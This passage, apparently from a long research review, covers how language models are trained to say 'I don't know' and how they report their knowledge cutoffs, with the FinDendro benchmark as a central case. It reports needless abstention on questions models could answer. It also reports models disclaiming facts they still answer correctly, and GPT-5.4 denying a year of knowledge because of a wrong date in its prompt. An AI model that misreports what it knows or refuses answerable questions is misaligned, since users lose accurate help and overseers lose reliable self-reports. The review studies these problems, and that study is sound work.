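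Small models usually stopped after what looked like a random number of entries. Models from all three families began to stop in the right place once they had enough parameters and the training data included enough diarists. Meta's OPT-125M answered 92% of the test questions perfectly after training on 32,000 diarists. The smallest Flan-T5 model scored 13%, close to the 12.5% expected from a model that remembered every entry but guessed how many there were, since diarists were equally likely to have any number of entries from one to eight.

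The small Flan-T5 models struggled mainly to combine information from separate documents, rather than to remember it. Merging each diarist's entries into one document made all the Flan-T5 models almost perfect. More data didn't always help. The smallest OPT model, with 7 million parameters, did best with 4,000 diarists and got worse with more.

Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models know how much they know about these diarists. But the models may simply have learned a number for each name, such as three for Tom. Or they may continue after each entry only if the next heading is familiar. The training data contains "Tom's Diary Entry 3" but not "Tom's Diary Entry 4", so a recognition signal like the one for names could determine when a model stops.

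Tests with partly written answers give some evidence about how the models stop. When an answer began with the second entry, the models continued with the third and fourth as usual, so they were following the entry numbers and not just counting the entries already written. When it began with the last entry followed by the first, they continued in order but eventually skipped some entries, including the last. The text already written therefore affects what a model recalls, but the results don't show whether models stop by using a stored number or by checking for familiar headings.

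With either method, the stopping point would depend on what the model had learned about each diarist, whereas a memorised phrase such as "I don't know" need not. In that limited sense, the behaviour counts as awareness of how much the model has learned. But the numbered headings make the task unusually easy, because facts about a real topic don't come in a numbered series with a clear end. Every diarist also had at least one entry, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would invent a diary for a name it had never encountered.

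A stronger test would add a fourth entry for Tom after training, without any new example of a complete answer. A model that checks for familiar headings should continue to the fourth entry, while one that relies on a stored count of entries might still stop at three.

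## How models are trained to say they do not know

To train a model to abstain, developers first have to find out which questions it can answer. Nobody has a list of what a model has learned, so most methods test the model and turn the results into training labels.

### The basic procedure

1. Collect thousands of questions that have reference answers.
2. Have the model answer each question, once or several times, and check the answers.
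3. Label a question "known" if the model succeeds often enough, and "unknown" otherwise.
4. Pair each known question with a correct answer and each unknown question with "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this training, which checks one answer from the model per question to decide whether the model knows it. The main method trains on the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the question is known and "I am unsure" if it is not, so the trained model answers first and then says whether it is sure. A variant replaces the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "It is not known".

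Zhang and colleagues tested the variant with LLaMA-13B on factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. The trained model answered 44% of the test questions and got 87% of those right. Before training, it answered 79% of those same questions correctly, but only 42% of the whole test, so the training mostly taught it to pick questions it could already answer.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, measured knowledge more finely by sampling ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat to each of about 88,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For a known question, the training target was one of the model's own correct answers. For an unknown question, it was a fixed sentence beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". They called the result an Idk ("I don't know") dataset.

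An Idk dataset is specific to one model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for Mistral 7B or Baichuan2 7B, its correct answers fell from 29% of the test questions to 18% and 9%, respectively. They conclude that the labels have to match the model's own knowledge. But the other two models' datasets also contained more "I don't know" targets, which would make any model more cautious. A fairer comparison would have kept the number of those targets equal.

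### A model that is right three times in ten

If a model answers a question about a minor chess player's birthplace ten times and names the right city three times, whether the question is labeled as known or unknown for training depends on the labeling rule.

| Labelling rule | Label | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Check one answer | Depends on the answer the model happens to give | Either |
| Known if at least 30% are right | Known | The correct city |
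| Known if at least 50% are right | Unknown | "I don't know" |
| Known only if all ten are right | Unknown | "I don't know" |
| Keep only questions with all ten right or all ten wrong | None | Question dropped |

Chance also affects the label. If the model's true success rate on a question is 30%, ten samples will contain at least three correct answers about 62% of the time. Under the 30% rule, the question would be labeled unknown in more than a third of attempts.

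Cheng and colleagues mostly used the strictest threshold, so a question the model got right nine times in ten counted as unknown. By this standard, the model knew 45% of the test questions. After fine-tuning, it abstained on 84% of the unknown questions, but also on 43% of the known ones.

They report that a higher threshold makes a model more truthful. Their truthfulness score is the share of questions the model answers correctly plus the share that are labeled unknown and on which it abstains. A higher threshold labels more questions as unknown, so more abstentions count as truthful. At the strictest threshold, a model that declined every question would score 55%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from how the score is defined, and the threshold is better understood as a choice about how much risk of error to accept.

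### Leaving out the doubtful cases

Questions of middling difficulty for a model make poor training examples, whether they are labeled known or unknown. A model can be trained to answer one question because it made a lucky guess, and to say "I don't know" to an equally hard one because a checker rejected the format of its correct answer.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, removed such questions with the help of a probe. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict from the model's activations whether it would answer correctly. For each remaining question, they then calculated

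distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where x is the list of activations at the end of the question, and w and b are the probe's fitted values. This is the distance from the boundary at which the probe's prediction changes from "right" to "wrong". Among the questions nearest the boundary, the probe did little better than guessing (AUROC below 0.6). The researchers kept the 25% of questions farthest away, used the probe's predictions to label them, and fine-tuned on those.

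The main score, out of 100, combines how well a model keeps its correct answers with how well it abstains on questions it used to get wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 after training on the farthest quarter of the questions, 74.6 on a quarter from the middle, and 73.2 on the nearest quarter. Training with ordinary labels and no filter gave 75.0. A stricter filter that kept only 6.25% of the questions reduced the score to 68.1.

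A simpler filter achieved about half of this improvement, with a score of 76.2. It keeps only questions that the model gets right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten. An and colleagues describe this filter as inferior to their method, but it scored higher than a second version of their method, which uses the activations from the end of the answer and scored 75.6.

Both filters leave the model without examples of what to say when it is partly sure. The probe may also favour questions with obvious cues, such as very famous or very strange names, which could teach the model to rely on them. Even with cleaner labels, when An and colleagues raised the share of training questions that had answers, the model gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

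### Training on preferences

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model only the response it should produce, while preference training also shows it a worse response to the same question. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of their data, then sampled its responses to the other half. They ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" when the model knew the answer, and "I don't know" above the model's wrong answer when it didn't.

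One way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ] )

Here y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one, π is the probability the model now assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this directly discourages abstention on known questions.

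The researchers also trained a separate reward model on the pairs and used it to select the best of ten responses. The table gives results as shares of all test questions.

| Method | Correct answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% |

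DPO restored the correct answers that fine-tuning had suppressed, but the model abstained on only 70% of the unknown questions, down from 84%. Most of the change came from the model answering more often, and the total rose by only three points.

### Setting a price on errors

Reinforcement learning can work without labelling questions in advance. A program checks each response, and the reward depends on whether the model was right, was wrong or abstained. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing, as standard benchmark scoring does.

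Models trained in this way don't reliably become cautious when a user describes a penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on a medical exam with 1,273 questions and an "I don't know" option. No model chose that option, even when the prompt included a 100-point penalty for an error. On harder science questions, the same penalty raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 5% to 21%.

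Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into training. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the threshold is 1/2, and with λ = 3, it is 3/4. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore answer when λ = 1, because answering has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It should abstain when λ = 3, because the expected value falls to 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. For the chess player's birthplace, with p = 0.3, answering has a positive expected value only if λ is below 3/7. The rule matches the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed if λ is set to their deduction, t/(1−t).

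Other researchers use the same idea with different numbers. *TruthRL* (2025) sets λ to 1, which fixes the threshold at 50% for every question, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for abstaining, a, which makes the threshold (1 + a)/2. A reward of 0.5 gives the same 75% threshold as λ = 3.

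### What different penalties do

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics, each with a different penalty.

| λ | Threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

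Comparing the rows gives a rough check of the rule. When λ goes from 5 to 10, correct answers fall by 19.0 points and wrong ones by 2.5, so a model would have been right on about 88% of the problems it newly declined. This is between the two thresholds, as the rule predicts. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 5 also fit. The step from 1 to 2 does not, because the model declined problems it would have gotten right about 90% of the time.

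These results concern problems a model can or can't solve, rather than facts it may never have learned, though the researchers found a similar trade-off on medical questions. They also trained one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 points as the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across the separate models, each trained with a fixed penalty. Training with a fixed penalty therefore seems to produce a tendency to abstain that suits that penalty, rather than an estimate of p that the model can easily use with other penalties.

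The training algorithm can also weaken the effect of λ. GRPO, a common choice, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains two abstentions and six errors. The average reward is −0.75λ and the standard deviation is about 0.43λ, so each abstention gets a normalized reward of 0.75λ/0.43λ, or about 1.73. *EchoSpec* (2026) proves that λ cancels in every group made up of errors and abstentions, so in these groups a penalty of 20 encourages abstention no more than a penalty of 1. *KARL* (2026) finds that such groups dominate the learning of abstention. The size of λ still matters in groups that include a correct answer.

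If all eight responses to a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO. A model that has begun to decline everything can then get stuck. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) says other researchers have reported this problem as an "abstention trap". On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles reached 97% early in training and then fell to about 10%, while the model kept declining nearly all the hard ones.

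### Training a model to explain what is missing

When a model says it does not know, it should often explain why. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to do this. Their unanswerable questions lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or have no available answer. One example is to find the value of x² + y when y is undefined. A good response says "I don't know" and points out that the value of y is missing.

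The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model. They then used GRPO on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions, with these rewards:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

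A second language model judged the explanations. A correctly formatted response earned one more point in every case.

Liang and colleagues then removed parts of the training one at a time.

| Model | Accuracy, answerable | Abstention, answerable | Abstention, unanswerable | Right explanation, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
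| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No initial fine-tuning | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

When trained without unanswerable questions, the model abstained on only 4.4% of such questions, less often than before training. Learning to solve problems therefore did not teach it to recognize when a problem had no solution. The initial fine-tuning contributed most to the explanations, and reinforcement learning alone produced hardly any.

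In the same row, the version trained without unanswerable questions was ten points more accurate on answerable questions than Liang and colleagues' model, and it almost never declined to answer one. Liang and colleagues say that their model keeps its performance on answerable questions, which is true in comparison with the original model but not with this version.

The original model already had some ability to say it did not know. Putting five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised its abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%.

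These rewards would be wrong for questions that have answers the model doesn't know. "Where was Brenda Johnston born?" has an answer, so it would count as answerable, and a model that honestly declined would lose a point while one that guessed "Portland" would lose nothing. Even a model with no chance of being right would score best by declining only when it thought the question was more likely than not unanswerable. This training teaches a model to find faults in questions, which is different from finding gaps in its own knowledge.

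### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead train a model to state how confident it is and leave the decision about abstaining until later. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate confidence. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

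p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward's slope with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². In the chess player's case, with p = 0.3, a model that states 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.09, while one that states 90% has an expected reward of −0.27.

Because p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why this depends on the penalty. The Brier score gives the model no incentive to choose an answer it knows is wrong, but a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can create one. Under the logarithmic penalty, a model that is right half the time would expect at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while giving an answer it knew to be wrong, with zero confidence, would earn 0.

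In theory, a perfectly calibrated RLCR model needs no retraining when the penalty for errors changes, because the developer can have it abstain whenever q is below λ/(1 + λ). Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their own on the mathematics problems. With λ = 1, RLCR answered 87.3% correctly and 7.4% incorrectly, close to the 87.6% and 6.3% of the model trained on the penalty. With λ = 10, both answered fewer than 3% incorrectly, but RLCR answered only 42.7% correctly, compared with 62.9% for the model trained on the penalty.

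RLCR's results were almost identical at thresholds of 67% and 83%, so the model must rarely have stated a confidence between those values. Its stated confidence was too coarse for decisions that depend on small differences. The developers of the competing method made this comparison, and their method needs a new model for each penalty. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the confidence approach by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

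An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, base confidence on agreement between answers. They sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and reward the model for saying "sure" when its answer belongs to a group of at least five and "unsure" otherwise. If a model wrongly answered "Chicago" in eight of ten samples when asked where Obama was born, this reward would encourage it to say "sure". A separate reward favors correct answers, but it doesn't correct the stated confidence.

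### Labels that go out of date

A label records whether a model could answer a question when it was tested, but fine-tuning can change that. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) measured this effect by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the questions it answered most reliably. Accuracy rose on 69% of the questions that the model had answered correctly less than half the time. An "I don't know" label on such a question can therefore become false before training ends, which the paper identifies as a major cause of needless abstention.

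The R-Tuning results support the same conclusion. LLaMA-13B answered 42% of the test questions correctly before training and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning with no abstention. Some of the gain probably came from learning the expected format, which would mean the model knew more than its labels suggested. Zhang and colleagues' main method creates another conflict by teaching the model the correct answer to an unknown question and the words "I am unsure" at the same time.

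Evaluations can hide such changes. An and Xu sort test questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, and their scores leave out questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. There must have been many of these, because their method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on their main test from 49% to 59%.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because it rewards the model's current answers. If the model starts to get a question right, the training begins to reward it for answering. But these updates stop when the training stops. Suppose a developer later trains the model on a document that gives Brenda Johnston's birthplace. If the model had simply learned to decline questions about her, the document would not train it to stop declining, and its "I don't know" would now be false. Later training can also weaken a fact that the model learned to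 state with confidence, so that it still answers confidently when it no longer knows. To keep the labels accurate, the developer would have to retest the model after each change and repeat the abstention training with new labels.

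## What models say about their own cutoff and dated knowledge

A model's answer to when its training data end can come from at least four sources. A developer may have put a date in the prompt or in the fine-tuning examples. The model may also repeat a date from text about an earlier model, or infer one from the most recent events it can recall. Only the inferred date depends on what the model itself has learned.

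### Where a self-reported cutoff comes from

OpenAI adds a sentence stating the knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's instructions, even when developers haven't asked for it. In the thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* on OpenAI's developer forum, someone replying on the company's behalf explained that without the sentence, the model "doesn't know the limit of its knowledge" and makes more mistakes about events from the last year.

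A model may repeat such a date even if it is wrong. In another thread, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt, and would not "state reliably" anything later. Another user got the model to give news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. These are only two users' reports, but they suggest that a wrong date in the prompt can make a model deny a year of knowledge that it has.

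*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a similar example with GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt put its cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Either way, changing the cutoff in the prompt changed the model's answer, although its weights stayed the same.

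Fine-tuning can supply a date too, just as it largely determined which year van Adrichem and colleagues' models gave as the present.

The cutoff dates mentioned in a model's pretraining text are nearly always too early for that model, because they belong to older models whose data had already been collected when the text was written. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card gives a cutoff of June 2024, and the system message in OpenAI's standard chat format for the model includes the same date. Yet GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021 in LLMLagBench. Early ChatGPT models had that cutoff, and people copied their answers widely onto the web, so GPT-OSS probably learned the date there. Pęzik and colleagues also found that Claude 3 Opus answered "2021", though Anthropic gives August 2023.

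### Why an inferred date comes out too early

To infer its cutoff, a model would have to find the latest period it knows about. But text about the last months before the cutoff is sparse. Suppose people write 20 articles a month about a typical event, and a model needs to train on 100 articles about an event to recall it. The model will then recall no typical events from the last five months, and if it infers its cutoff from the latest one it recalls, its estimate will be five months too early. It could add a few months to correct for this, but only if it had learned how quickly text about an event accumulates.

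Models can also recall older facts instead of newer ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models mostly name real but earlier champions or officeholders, so a model that dates its knowledge by the first one it recalls may be several years off.

### The same question with and without a claim to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* introduces FinDendro, a benchmark that measures both what models know about dated facts and what they say they know. It has 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026, of which 1,353 are monthly economic figures, 540 are month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 are monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Each fact appears in four separate prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, the prompts are:

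- **Value:** What was inflation in June 2023? The options are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
- **Recall:** Recall the value from memory. Each percentage appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess.
- **Predict:** Predict the value. Each percentage appears once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome.
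- **Dated predict:** Assume that today is 31 May 2023, and answer as you would on that date. The options are the same as for Predict.

A model could often pick the right number without remembering it, because many of these figures barely change from month to month. For 47% of the numerical facts, the option closest to the previous month's value is correct. The researchers left these out when measuring knowledge, which reduced the numerical facts to 1,007. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy over increases, decreases and unchanged months. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. With four options for the numerical facts and three for the rate decisions, chance accuracy on the 1,340 controlled facts is

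(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

### Finding where knowledge and claims end

To find where a model's knowledge ends, the researchers use its accuracy on controlled facts from 2015–2020, B, and chance accuracy, C. The threshold is halfway between them:

T = C + ½(B − C)

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above T. Its claims to know end in the last quarter for which the share of "I know" answers stays above half its 2015–2020 level.

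For example, suppose a model is 81% accurate on facts from 2015–2020 and claims to know 60% of them. The accuracy threshold is 0.27 + ½(0.81 − 0.27) = 0.54, and the claim threshold is 0.30. Each average in this example combines a quarter with the one before it.

| Quarter | Accuracy | Two-quarter average | Claims to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.78 | – | 0.52 |
| Q2 2024 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
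| Q3 2024 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Q4 2024 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Q1 2025 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The average falls below 0.54 in the fourth quarter of 2024, so knowledge ends in the third quarter. Claims are still above 0.30 in the fourth quarter, so they continue for one quarter after knowledge ends.

The results for four real models were:

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
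|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | Oct 2024 | Sep 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Jul 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 |

GPT-5's dates agree closely. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each report exactly the date their developer gives, though their measured knowledge of these facts ends much earlier. We would expect this if they were repeating a date they had been given rather than inferring one.

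Llama's claims of knowledge extend seven quarters past the point where its knowledge ends. The gap is still six or seven quarters when the thresholds are set at one third instead of one half. GPT-4o's gap is less certain, because the same change increases it from one quarter to six.

Llama's result covers only these values, not everything the model knows about 2022. Jia found that Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative, could recall financial outcomes up to December 2023, but that test used a lower threshold and different questions. Llama 3.3 may claim to know an exchange rate from 2022 because the period is familiar, even if it hasn't retained the number, which would be the same mistake as with the famous actor's wedding.

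### How often the claims are right

The last column of the next table compares a model's accuracy on facts it says it knows with its accuracy on facts it says it doesn't know, within the same period.

| Model | Correct values | Claims to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when disclaiming | Difference within periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | 18 points |
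| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | 8 points |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | 39 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | 28 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% | 6 points |

GPT-5 picks the right value for 76% of the controlled facts but claims to know only about 45% of them, a gap of 31 points. The 45% follows from GPT-5 disclaiming 46% of the controlled facts inside its knowledge window and all of those after it. GPT-5 claims to know 38% of the full set of 2,226 facts, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 76%. The two small Qwen models err in the other direction, claiming to know about 70% of the facts while scoring little better than chance.

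All four larger models are more accurate on facts they claim to know than on facts they disclaim. But models are usually more accurate on older facts and also more likely to claim to know them, so a model could appear to know what it knows just by disclaiming anything recent. The researchers therefore compared claimed and disclaimed facts from the same five-year block before 2021, or the same half-year from 2021 on. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy difference from 34 points to 18, so the period accounted for about half of it. The remaining differences were clearly above zero for all four models.

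The comparison doesn't control for the kind of fact. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the share prices but was right about 59% of them. For Federal Reserve decisions, its claims and accuracy were much closer. A model that had learned to deny knowing any share price could produce some of the remaining difference without assessing whether it remembered each one.

### Are the models hiding what they know?

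The 61% accuracy on facts that GPT-5 disclaims includes facts from after its knowledge ends. Inside its knowledge window, accuracy on disclaimed facts is 75%, compared with 33% afterwards. The 33% is slightly above chance, perhaps because the model can sometimes extrapolate a trend. If GPT-5 guessed equally well inside the window, it must have had useful information about a share k of the disclaimed facts, where

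k + 0.33(1 − k) = 0.75

This gives k ≈ 0.63, so GPT-5 had enough information to pick the right value for nearly two thirds of the facts it disclaimed inside the window.

GPT-5 may not be hiding knowledge when it says it doesn't know a value and then picks the correct one, because choosing from four options requires less than knowing the value. In the Recall task, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the correct $55.51 as its best guess. The options are about one typical monthly change apart, so a model that remembers only that Intel traded in the mid-fifties could choose $55.51 and truthfully say that it didn't know the price. The differences between kinds of fact fit this explanation. The gaps are largest for share prices, where knowing the value means knowing it to the cent, and small for Federal Reserve decisions, where the correct option is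 the whole answer.

A cautious threshold could also explain the denials. Suppose GPT-5 claims to know a value only when it is at least 90% confident. It would then deny knowing many facts on which it is 60–90% confident and still get about three quarters of them right. Its 95% accuracy on the facts it claims to know fits such a threshold, and training that heavily penalizes errors could produce one. The FinDendro prompts don't specify how confident a model must be to claim knowledge.

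Neither explanation works as well for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was right on 65% of the facts it claimed to know and 53% of the facts inside its window that it said it didn't know, so its claims are a poor guide to what it knows at any threshold. GPT-4o's denials were more accurate. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it got 37% right inside its window and 32% right after it, so it seems to have known little about most of them.

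Researchers could test whether GPT-5 hides exact values by asking for Intel's price several times without offering answer options. If the model kept writing $55.51 after saying it didn't know the price, it would be masking its knowledge. If its answers ranged from $53 to $58, "I do not know this value" would be accurate.

The distinction makes little difference for financial backtests, which check how well a model would have predicted past events. Researchers may want to keep only the facts a model says it doesn't know, so that its correct answers count as predictions. With GPT-5, this filter would keep 46% of the facts inside the window, and the model would still get 75% of those right.

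### Telling a model that today is an earlier date

Another way to run a backtest is to tell the model to answer as of an earlier date. In FinDendro, this mostly changed the model's claims rather than its answers.

| Model | Claims to know: no date → earlier date | Accuracy: no date → earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
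| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

When told to answer from an earlier date, GPT-5 presented its answers as predictions, but their accuracy hardly changed. Someone answering on 31 May 2023 could not know June's inflation, so it was right for the role to claim not to know the outcome. But that person's prediction would also be less accurate than a memory of the result. Inside its knowledge window, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of these were right. After the window, its accuracy was 39%.

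Whether a model can ignore later knowledge depends on how directly the question asks for it. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three models an artificial cutoff and tested them with three sets of questions. The first asked directly about facts that had changed, such as who the US president was. The second asked for the earlier meaning of a word, such as "TikTok" in 2010. The third asked about events that a later development had affected. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should say the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

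The prompts worked on about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70% of the words and 19.2% of the indirectly affected events. The result for words is weaker than it looks because any shift toward the old meaning, however slight, counted as a success. Two models trained to reason at length did better on the indirectly affected events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of these questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3. The Olympics question requires a model to infer that the delay depends on the pandemic, and longer reasoning may help with that step.

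Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step can have the opposite effect. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used the same three kinds of questions but, among the factual and indirect ones, kept only those that every model could answer without a cutoff. On the indirect questions, GPT-4o gave the correct historical answer 50.5% of the time with the basic prompt and 25.1% when told to think step by step. The researchers suspect that the model writes down later facts as it reasons and then uses them.

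Models did better when asked to begin with two short statements, the first giving the cutoff and the second giving relevant facts known by that date. This raised GPT-4o's score to 66.4% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%.

Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, with 100 from each century since the thirteenth. After checking that the model could date every event correctly, they set cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event and asked whether an event with that name had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with the basic prompt and 89.5% with the two opening statements. But "no" is the right answer to every question with a cutoff, so a model that denied every event would score 100%. The test would also need events from before the cutoff, to check that the model still says "yes" when it should.

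### Training a model to check dates

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* tries to train models to apply a cutoff. Its method, temporal critique fine-tuning, starts with a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer. A stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, writes a critique that identifies any information in the answer from after the cutoff and ends with a verdict. Given a cutoff of May 2015, for example, the stronger model should accept an answer that describes Twitter as a site for short messages but reject one that mentions Elon Musk's purchase of it in 2022.

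Researchers then fine-tune a smaller model to write the same critique by minimising

−log p(c | x, t, y)

where x is the question, t the cutoff, y the candidate answer and c the critique with its verdict. The smaller model never trains directly on the right answer. In the tests, it answers questions without writing a critique first, so any improvement has to transfer from judging answers to producing them.

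To vary the training data, the researchers set each question's cutoff date 1, 14 or 30 days before the event, used two wordings to state it, and put that statement before or after the question. The next table shows the share of answers that revealed the later outcome.

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
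| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on answers | 35.2% | 41.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on critiques | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Training on critiques almost eliminated these answers. The effect also carried over to cutoff wordings and positions not in the training data, where the rate of these answers was 1.0–4.5%.

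The measure counts any answer that matches the later outcome, including a good forecast. An outcome is often easier to predict a day ahead than a month ahead, which could explain part of the steep fall for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini's rate hardly fell, which suggests it often ignored the cutoff.

A model could also score zero by declining every question about an event, and these results don't include questions whose answers were already known at the cutoff. A second task, writing encyclopedia-style descriptions as of an earlier date, is more informative because it also measures accuracy. Training on critiques reduced the share of claims from after the cutoff from 21.8% to 14.0% and raised accuracy from 61.7% to 66.2%. After training on critiques that checked only whether claims were true, the share of late claims was 22.0%, so the reduction depends on training the model to compare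 dates.

This skill, like answering for a writer in 1880, differs from recognising where the model's own data ends, because there the model has no later facts to compare with the date. If the training works as intended, it teaches the model to withhold knowledge when a user asks it to, so a later "I don't know" would hide something the model knows.

### Questions about things newer than the model

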